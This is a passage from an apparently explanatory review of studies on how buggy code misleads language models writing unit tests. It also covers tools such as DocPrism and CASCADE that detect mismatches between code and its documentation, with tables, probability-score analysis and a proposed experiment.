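| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The last column imitates an ordinary coding session, in which a user asks for a program and then for tests. The researchers inserted a known faulty program as the model's first reply, so that every model faced the same faults. Huang and colleagues had found that a model's own code misled it about half as much as code from elsewhere, though the difference varied widely between models. This setup doesn't test that finding, because the model didn't write the inserted program. The five losses in the column average 12.7 points, although the text gives 11.7.

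Once the code was visible, the description added only 1.9 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The researchers conclude that the models then relied mainly on the code. They also recorded whether each test *triggered* the fault, meaning its input made the faulty and correct programs return different results, regardless of what value the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but still detected the most.

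So the models that saw the code often chose an input that could have exposed the fault but then wrote the wrong expected value. The researchers didn't check the expected values directly, but neither the number of tests nor the share of code the tests ran could explain the differences in fault detection.

When models saw the code, their tests' detection rate stayed 13 to 16 points below the rate for the description alone, even if the models reasoned before writing tests, checked their tests afterwards, or summarised the code first. On one collection, tests written only from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the full descriptions and the code.

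### Counting the tests that protect a bug

A test that passes on faulty code doesn't necessarily repeat the fault. Huang and colleagues used the share of tests that passed on the faulty program to measure how far it misled models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen object in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* that most such tests check behaviour that the faulty and correct programs share.

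They instead ran every test on both the buggy version and the fixed one. A *misguided test* passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, so it enforces the buggy behavior. An *effective test* does the opposite and exposes the bug. The tests covered 318 Java functions with real bugs from 17 open-source projects, using 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They ran two of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 13 setups.

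About 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed version. Tests that pass on both versions can't reveal the bug, and they made up about 58% of all the tests the models wrote. In Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiment, where most conflicts affected many inputs, non-discriminating tests never exceeded 15%.

With buggy code in the prompt, each setup produced an average of 138 misguided tests and 104 effective ones, out of about 3,500. With the fixed code, the averages were 16 misguided and 304 effective. One buggy function was supposed to check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, but it returned False when the contents matched and were stored as different Java types. A model given this code wrote a test that expected False.

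A tester looking for the bug doesn't have the fixed code, so these figures measure the harm done by the faulty code rather than the benefit of a usable method. A single tendency could explain both results, since a model that always copies the code's behaviour will write misguided tests from buggy code and effective ones from fixed code.

### Evidence from token probabilities

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the buggy code made misguided tests more probable. They gave existing tests to three open models and calculated a *sequence score* for each test, which is the average log probability of its tokens:

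```text
score = (log P(token 1) + ... + log P(token n)) / n
```

Each probability depends on the code in the prompt and the test's earlier tokens. A score closer to zero means the model would be more likely to write that test. The team never used a model to score tests written by models from the same developer, in case it favoured a familiar style.

| Model that scored the tests | Misguided tests, buggy → fixed code | Effective tests, buggy → fixed code |
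|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 → −1.31 | −1.30 → −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 → −1.75 | −1.75 → −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 → −2.43 | −2.50 → −2.42 |

All three models assigned higher probability to misguided tests when the prompt contained the buggy code, and to effective tests when it contained the fixed code. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference for misguided tests was 0.10, so each token was about 10% more probable on average with the buggy code.

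The scores are model outputs, although Zhao and colleagues call this evidence from inside the model. They don't show where in the network the effect occurs, as activation patching can. They are also averages over the whole test, including its name, set-up and inputs, so they can't show how much of the change came from the expected value.

### Replacing the code with a generated description

In the proposed remedy, a model first writes a docstring that describes what the function is meant to do, without quoting the code. It then writes tests from that docstring, with the original code removed from the prompt. In a stronger version, the model must look for logical errors and missing checks before it describes the corrected behaviour.

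| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Functions with an effective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code, with instructions to analyse it for bugs | 174 | 138 | 54 |
| Buggy code and the generated docstring | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Neither code nor docstring | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Generated docstring only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Docstring written after a search for bugs | 87 | 230 | 87 |

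The numbers are averages per setup, and the last column is out of 318 functions. Every prompt also included the function's name, its inputs and the surrounding class. Models exposed bugs in more functions with only that context than when they were given the buggy code too. The names and context must have carried useful information about the intended behaviour, and the models used that information less when they were given the code.

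Adding the docstring beside the code helped only slightly, as adding the description had in the five-model experiment. Removing the code made the docstring useful.

The docstring can still repeat the bug. Zhao's team inspected 636 docstrings from the stronger version, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Gemini's docstrings repeated the bug in 15% of cases and described the correct behaviour in 62%. For Qwen, the figures were 21% and 47%. Half of the Gemini docstrings that repeated the bug led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of its other docstrings. Even when Gemini's docstrings described the correct behaviour, its tests exposed the bug for only 80 of 198 functions.

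The extra step requires one more call to the model and produces some false alarms. When a model infers an intention the programmer never had, its tests can fail on both versions of the function. The share of tests that did so rose from 16% with buggy code to 18% with the stronger docstrings. In a separate check on code without bugs, the share of tests that failed rose from 37.5% to 39.0% on average, but by 8 to 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.

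The gains may also be larger than they would be on private code. The bugs come from Defects4J, a public collection, so the models may have seen the fixed functions in training and used them to write correct docstrings. Zhao and colleagues argue that the improvement came from the specifications and not from memorised tests, but the models could still have remembered the corrected code.

### Tools that throw away failing tests

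Many test generators run each new test and keep it only if it passes. This removes tests that crash or contain invented expected values, but it also removes every test that exposes a bug. In Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiment, such a filter would have discarded all the cue-consistent assertions for the functions with altered code.

Mathews and Nagappan tested two tools of this kind, CoverAgent and CoverUp, on 287 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course. CoverAgent discards failing tests and tells the model not to write similar ones. It keeps passing tests only if they make the suite run more of the code. CoverUp asks the model to repair failing tests. For comparison, the researchers used Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without running them.

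| Tool | Suites kept | Kept suites that expose the bug and pass on a correct solution | Kept suites that pass only on the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 287 | 194 | 12 |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 0 | 171 |
| CoverUp | 91 | 0 | 62 |

The paper describes these counts as tests, but they match the number of programs, so they must be whole suites. The 12 for Copilot therefore undercounts the suites with a test that expects the buggy behavior. If a suite also has a test that exposes the bug, it fails on both the buggy and the correct program and is left out of the 12. Copilot had 66 suites that failed on both. Even if all 66 contained a test that expects the buggy behavior, the total would be 78 of 287, or 27%, compared with 60% for CoverAgent and 68% for CoverUp.

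Discarding tests doesn't fully explain the difference, because a filter can't turn a good test into a misguided one. The repeated attempts probably contribute too. When a tool reports a failure and prompts the model for another version, the easiest way to pass is to write a test that expects what the code already returns. CoverAgent could also add tests over several rounds, which gave each suite more chances to include a misguided one. The tools may also have used different models from Copilot.

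Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they returned error messages to the model. Over three rounds of revision, prompts with buggy code gained an average of 32 misguided tests and 18 effective ones. Prompts with the generated docstring instead gained 18 misguided tests and 36 effective ones.

Mathews and Nagappan also tried the two tools on a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library whose Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1 for more than three years. Both tools generated tests that encoded a 1 and then discarded them.

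*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found the same problem in *regression testing*, which checks that a change hasn't altered existing behaviour. Generated tests enforced a fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed one, depending on the project. The usual procedure would have discarded the tests that revealed faults. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced faults expected the program to raise an error, so they recorded a failure as correct behaviour. *TestMap* (2026) describes a tool that keeps failed tests as evidence, since a failure may come from a bad test, unclear behaviour or a real defect.

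### Why the results point in opposite directions

Abdelsalam and colleagues found that models followed a comment that contradicted the code, while the studies of buggy code found that models followed the code. Some of these results don't conflict, because Zhao's main comparison and Copilot's tests for `find_sum` involved no written description, so the models had only a name and some context besides the code. The prompts that contained both a description and faulty code allow a closer comparison.

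Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model follows the comment in 40 of 100 conflicts and the code in the other 60. If researchers count answers that match the code as correct, and the model scores 100% when the comment agrees with the code, conflicting comments lower its score by 40 points and it appears to trust comments too much. If they instead count tests that match the comment as correct, and the model scores 100% when it sees only the comment, adding faulty code lowers its score by 60 points and it appears to trust code too much.

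How much a description helps also depends on what is measured. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding a description to faulty code recovered most of the lost bug detection but none of the lost accuracy. In the five-model experiment, it recovered little of the lost detection.

Scoring can't account for everything, because models in Abdelsalam's experiment often wrote the specific value that a false comment implied. How obvious the contradiction is may explain more. The even/odd conflict affects every input, and a model can detect it from one word and one digit. The researchers in the five-model experiment excluded the faults that were easiest to expose, so their descriptions and programs probably agreed on most inputs. A description may also omit the unusual case where the code goes wrong. For example, if it specifies only a check that two texts are equal, a model has to decide whether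 the storage type matters, and the code supplies an answer.

This explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but nobody has tested it properly. Huang and colleagues varied how closely the text of a faulty program resembled a correct one, and GPT-4's accuracy on one collection changed only from 75.7% to 78.1%. But textual similarity is a poor measure of how obvious a fault is, because changing one digit can reverse every result. In the five-model experiment, vague descriptions worked well when the code was absent. The models could often fill the gaps correctly without the code, so it must have done more than supply missing details.

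The position of the text could also matter, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation. Abdelsalam's comments were part of the code, while a task description usually comes before it as a separate request. The reasoning models in Lam and colleagues' study also seemed to treat comments as authoritative. However, when Huang's team put its descriptions into HumanEval's docstring format, the accuracy of the tests still depended on the faulty code.

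A model's skill at reading code should also matter. By the earlier break-even calculation, relying on a comment is more often the better choice for a model that reads code poorly. Abdelsalam's models were small, while those in the studies of buggy code were mostly larger. In Zhao's study, 4.6% of tests from reasoning setups were misguided, compared with 2.9% from the others. Setups that wrote a larger share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.72).

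Huang's team, however, found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how easily faulty code misleads it, though writing code and tracing it are different skills. In Haroon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2's tests matched the altered code less often than those of the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Correctly tracing faulty code also gives a model no reason to treat the fault as intended behaviour.

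On this evidence, scoring explains much of the apparent reversal, and any real reversal most likely comes from plainness. Reading skill probably also contributes. Position has the least support as an explanation.

### An experiment to separate the causes

No published experiment seems to vary all four of these together. A suitable one could start with new, unpublished functions whose intended behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. For example, a shop takes 10% off orders of 100 or more:

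```python
def compute(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

Changing one operator creates either a narrow fault or a broad one:

| Condition in the code | Result for 50 | Result for 100 | Result for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total >= 100` (correct) | 50 | 90 | 135 |
| `total > 100` (narrow fault) | 50 | 100 | 135 |
| `total < 100` (broad fault) | 45 | 100 | 150 |

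For an order of 100, the correct value is 90 and both faulty versions return 100. The researchers could therefore ask models for the expected value of `compute(100)` under each fault, keeping the input and the two competing answers the same. If models chose 90 more often with the broad fault, that would mean their answers depend on how obvious the contradiction is. A vaguer description, "take 10% off large orders", would show what models do when the description doesn't determine the correct value.

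The same sentence could appear as a comment above the function, as a docstring inside it, or in a separate message before or after the code. The researchers should test several sizes of model from one family, with and without written reasoning. They would first ask each model to predict the function's output without the description, to measure how well it reads the code.

The researchers would also need to run every model with the description alone and with the code alone. They could then report how often a model given both produced the description's value, the code's value or neither, instead of counting only losses from one baseline. They should tell the model in every condition to test the intended behaviour, because an instruction to write passing tests would favour the code.

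In a second round, the models would choose their own inputs. A model might answer 90 whenever someone asks about an order of 100, but never choose 100 as a test input.

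## Checks that bring a conflict to light

A developer who can't tell whether a comment or its code is wrong can still find out that they disagree, ideally before a model writes tests from either one. The obvious method is to ask a model, but its answer can depend on how the question is worded. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `startsWithAny`, a Java library function that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. The documentation said the function ignored case, but the code was case-sensitive. When asked whether there was an inconsistency, GPT-4.1-mini usually said there was none. When asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, it sometimes correctly said they were not, but it gave the right reason only once. Even then it was guessing, because the letters are compared in another function.

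### Comparing text and code without running anything

Asking a model to list inconsistencies also produces far too many. With ordinary prompts, Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B flagged over 90% of documented functions. Many of its complaints were about details that the documentation left out, which is rarely a mistake, since a description is supposed to be shorter than the code. Their tool, DocPrism, handles omissions separately:

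1. The model summarises the documentation and then the code.
2. It answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the documentation describes something the code lacks, whether the code does what the documentation describes, and whether the code does something the documentation omits.
3. For each problem, it quotes the relevant passage and explains the mismatch.
4. An ordinary program deletes everything listed under the third question and displays the rest.

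Telling the model not to report omissions didn't work, much as telling models to ignore comments often failed. The model still flagged 98% of a set of 52 functions, while DocPrism flagged 14%. DocPrism's *precision* (the share of flagged functions that really had a mismatch) and *recall* (the share of real mismatches that it flagged) were both 0.71. Because the set was small, each score represents about five functions out of seven.

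Precision was 0.63 on the larger sample of 1,991 functions. Nearly half of the incorrect reports came from misreading the code or the documentation, and another 35% came from missing information about what another function did. For example, one function was documented as printing bug information, which it got by calling `info()`. The model didn't have the code inside `info()`, so it reported a mismatch.

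Tools that detect outdated comments can score much higher on artificial examples than on real code. One such model, C4RLLaMA, had a precision of 0.83 on examples that paired code with documentation from an earlier version. When tested on 500 real Java functions, it flagged all of them, and its precision was about 0.08.

### Testing the comment

Running tests can settle questions that reading can't, such as how `startsWithAny` treats capitals. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) proposed this approach, which they called *document testing*, in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, because comments written by models were often wrong. About a fifth of the comments written by GPT-4, the best of the three models they tried, contained a false statement.

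One team gave GPT-3.5 a function's name, inputs and comment, along with some help on how to call it, but withheld the code so that it wouldn't influence the tests. The model turned the comment into claims of the form "when this happens, the function does that" and wrote three tests for each, which the team then ran. According to one comment, looking up an unknown column in a table returned an empty value, but the test for that claim failed because the function raised an error.

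A failed test doesn't prove that a comment is wrong, since the test itself may be faulty. Kang and colleagues therefore treat each result as evidence and combine the results with Bayes' rule. If p is the probability that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and q is the probability that it passes when the comment is inaccurate, then:

```text
odds that the comment is accurate, after testing
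    = odds before testing × (p / q)^passes × ((1 − p) / (1 − q))^failures
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test passes with probability p = 0.8 if the comment is accurate and q = 0.6 if it is not. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 1.33, and each failure halves them, so one failure cancels out about 2.4 passes. If the odds start at 2 to 1, three passes and two failures bring them to about 1.2 to 1. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when a model writes three tests from one misread claim.

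In the experiments, the method worked best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass. This makes sense because a single false statement makes a comment inaccurate, however many true ones surround it. The best AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One cut-off removed 46% of the inaccurate comments but also 28% of the accurate ones. These results are modest, but none of the nine existing methods the team tried, including asking the model directly, distinguished accurate comments from inaccurate ones to a statistically significant degree.

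### Writing the function a second time

CASCADE also tests the documentation, but it adds a way to filter out bad tests:

1. A model lists the behaviours described in the documentation and writes a test for each.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them. If they still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE reports nothing.
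3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation, without the original code for that function.
4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version and compares the results.

| Result on existing code | Result on new version | How CASCADE treats the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Ignores it |
| Fail | Fail | Ignores it, because the test is probably wrong |
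| Fail | Pass | Counts it as evidence of a mismatch |
| Pass | Fail | Distrusts the new version and reports nothing for this function |

A correct test for `startsWithAny` would check that "HELLO world!" begins with "hell", as the documentation implied. This test fails on the existing code and passes on the new version. A mistaken test might require the text to begin with every string in the list, and it would fail on both versions.

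Kiecker's team evaluated CASCADE on 71 Java functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation, and on the same functions after the correction.

| Rule for reporting a mismatch | Real mismatches reported | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the existing code | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| A failing test passes on the new version | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
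| The same, and no passing test fails on the new version | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Using the second version of the function removed most of the false alarms, but also more than half of the real mismatches CASCADE had found. For most of the mismatches that CASCADE missed, the tests either didn't compile or didn't include an input that exposed the mismatch.

The precision of 0.88 also depends on the share of functions with a mismatch, which was half. When the team lowered that share to one in ten, close to the 11% that Xu and colleagues found in real projects, precision fell to 0.39. There were then about 24 false alarms alongside the same 15 real mismatches, because there were many more correct functions that could be wrongly flagged.

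The results from real projects were similar. In the nine that Kiecker and colleagues list, CASCADE checked 7,756 functions and raised 74 alarms, of which 30 were correct. The team considered 17 of these too minor to report and sent the other 13 to the developers, who have fixed 10. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the one in the main evaluation. The list includes only projects where CASCADE found something, so its precision across all 34 may have been lower.

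CASCADE flagged about 1% of those functions, while DocPrism flagged 17% of its own sample. A team with little time for false alarms would probably prefer CASCADE, even though it misses about four in five mismatches.

Some of the real conflicts CASCADE found were bugs in the code. A function in Bogus, a library that generates fake data, was supposed to return a random number between any two limits, but crashed when the lower limit was extremely large. In others, the documentation was at fault. A function in RustQuant, a finance library, set a new price and returned the difference from the old one, which its documentation didn't mention. CASCADE detects both kinds of problem in the same way, so a person has to decide which one it has found.

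### Using a trusted description to look for bugs

When a developer knows that a description is right, a model can use it to search for bugs in the code. *A Framework for Creating Non-Regressive Test Cases via Branch Consistency Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 441 faulty Java functions. Engineers wrote descriptions of the corrected versions. Without these descriptions, none of the four test generators exposed any faults, although one generator's tests covered 83% of the code's branches. With them, the three generators that used a language model each exposed faults in 6 functions (1.36%).

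The team's own tool, DISTINCT, exposed 3.39%, or 15 functions. It has the model list the branches in the code, correct that list against the description, and revise the tests until they match the corrected list. The 149% gain the paper reports is the relative increase from 1.36% to 3.39%. On 40 short exercise programs, DISTINCT raised the detection rate from 42.5% to 60%.

The figures on real projects are low partly because only 29% of DISTINCT's tests compiled. The 0% probably also reflects this particular set-up, since Zhao and colleagues' models exposed some bugs in similar code without any description. The descriptions were also better than most testers could expect, because the engineers wrote them for code that someone had already fixed.

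DISTINCT showed the model both the faulty code and the description. When Zhang and colleagues removed the code from the branch analysis, detection fell from 15 functions to 11. The difference is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about hiding the code completely, because faulty code can still show which inputs are worth testing. In Zhao's experiments, however, replacing the code with a generated docstring helped.

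### A procedure for one function

The earlier function, with the comment "return whether n is positive" and the code `return n >= 0`, shows how these ideas are related.

1. Derive the expected results from the comment alone. Give a model the comment and the type of input, but not the code, and ask it to write the comment's meaning as a function:

```python
def from_comment(n):
    return n > 0
```

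2. Get the actual results by running `compute`. Don't ask a model to predict them.

3. Search for inputs that give different results:

```python
[n for n in range(-100, 101) if compute(n) != from_comment(n)]
```

This returns `[0]`.

4. Put the difference to a person who knows the project: "For 0, the comment implies False and the code returns True. Which is intended?"

The person's answer settles whether to correct the code or the comment, and it supplies the expected value for a permanent test of `compute(0)`.

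| Step | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Derive expected results from the comment | Expected values copied from faulty code | Misreadings of the comment, and behaviour the comment omits |
| Run the code | Mistakes a model would make when tracing it | Behaviour that appears only in other conditions, such as on a certain date |
| Search for differences | Conflicts that affect only a few inputs | Conflicts on inputs outside the search |
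| Ask a person | A stale comment mistaken for a bug, or the reverse | Faults shared by the comment and the code, which produce no difference to ask about |

Few functions allow such a thorough search, because most take text, lists or several inputs at once. For those functions, a tester can try values on either side of each comparison in the code and each limit in the comment. Choosing inputs by reading the code does little harm once the expected results are fixed. In the five-model experiment described earlier, the problem seems to have been the expected values rather than the inputs.

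### When one model makes the same mistake twice

Suppose the model takes "positive" to include zero, a plausible mistake because the French mathematical term *positif* does include it. The model then writes `from_comment` with `>=`, the search returns an empty list, and the conflict goes unreported. CASCADE would miss it too, because tests based on the same misreading would all pass on the existing code.

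A mistake shared by the tests and the new code can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the comment is "return whether n is valid", and the existing code correctly returns True for zero. If the model misinterprets "valid" as "above zero", it may write the test `assert compute(0) == False` and a new version of the function that uses `>`. The test fails on the correct code and passes on the new version, and CASCADE counts that result as evidence of a mismatch. Kiecker and colleagues traced both false alarms in their balanced evaluation, and most of those in real projects, to shared mistakes of this kind.

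The second version of the function helps only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of those in the tests. If a model misread 10% of comments, the tests and the new version would both be wrong 1% of the time if the misreadings were independent, but 10% of the time if both came from the same misreading. Using a different model for the second version might help, but none of these studies measured how often two models misread the same comment. An expected result supplied by a person, such as what the function should return for 0, is a more independent check.

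If a model wrote the comment from faulty code, both may contain the same fault, as some generated docstrings did in Zhao's experiments.

### What models do when a requirement is unclear

Some comments have more than one reasonable meaning, so a single `from_comment` can hide the model's choice between them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, studied such choices by adding ambiguity to the descriptions of 1,304 programming tasks. For example, an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3.

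Models given the same ambiguous description several times often wrote programs that behaved differently. A tester could therefore check for ambiguity by asking for `from_comment` several times. If some versions used `>` and others `>=`, the comment would be unclear about zero, and the tester could ask a person what it means before comparing it with the code. Agreement between versions would be weaker evidence that the comment is clear, since a model may repeat the same misreading.

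Every model scored lower when descriptions were ambiguous, and GPT-4's score fell by more than 30%. As with Larbi and colleagues' contradictory descriptions, some of that loss may come from sensible answers that fail the original exercise's tests. For example, the original exercise was to multiply only the odd digits of a number, but the altered description read "the product of the digits". For 3526, the product of the odd digits is 15, while the product of all the digits is 180.

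Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise ambiguity. The models flagged most of the ambiguous descriptions but also many clear ones, much as models told to look for conflicting instructions asked too many questions. The models in Yang's tests usually couldn't find the source of the ambiguity or resolve it.

Code-writing tasks of this kind usually require the model to write a program straight away, so they don't show whether it would ask for clarification if it could. Gao and Chen provide some indirect evidence from working sessions in which agents could ask a user questions. The agents' first response to a failure, such as a failed test or a tool error, was to ask the user in only 9 of 2,034 cases. They read code in 631, repeated the same action in 404 and read documentation in 109. Many of these failures probably needed no clarification, so the low number doesn't show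 that the agents should have asked more often.

Agents seldom ran a test soon after reading documentation. They did so within their next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in their work. The gap remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the task. They suggest that agents may rely on the project's existing tests because checking against those takes less effort than checking against written descriptions.

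The finding that no agent explicitly checked code against documentation is weak evidence about comments, which the study didn't cover. The study also couldn't detect a comparison that a model made only in its reasoning, and most of the files were a poor basis for such a check. Instructions written for agents and the agents' own notes made up 60.5% of the documentation activity, while reference pages describing what functions do made up 1.3%.
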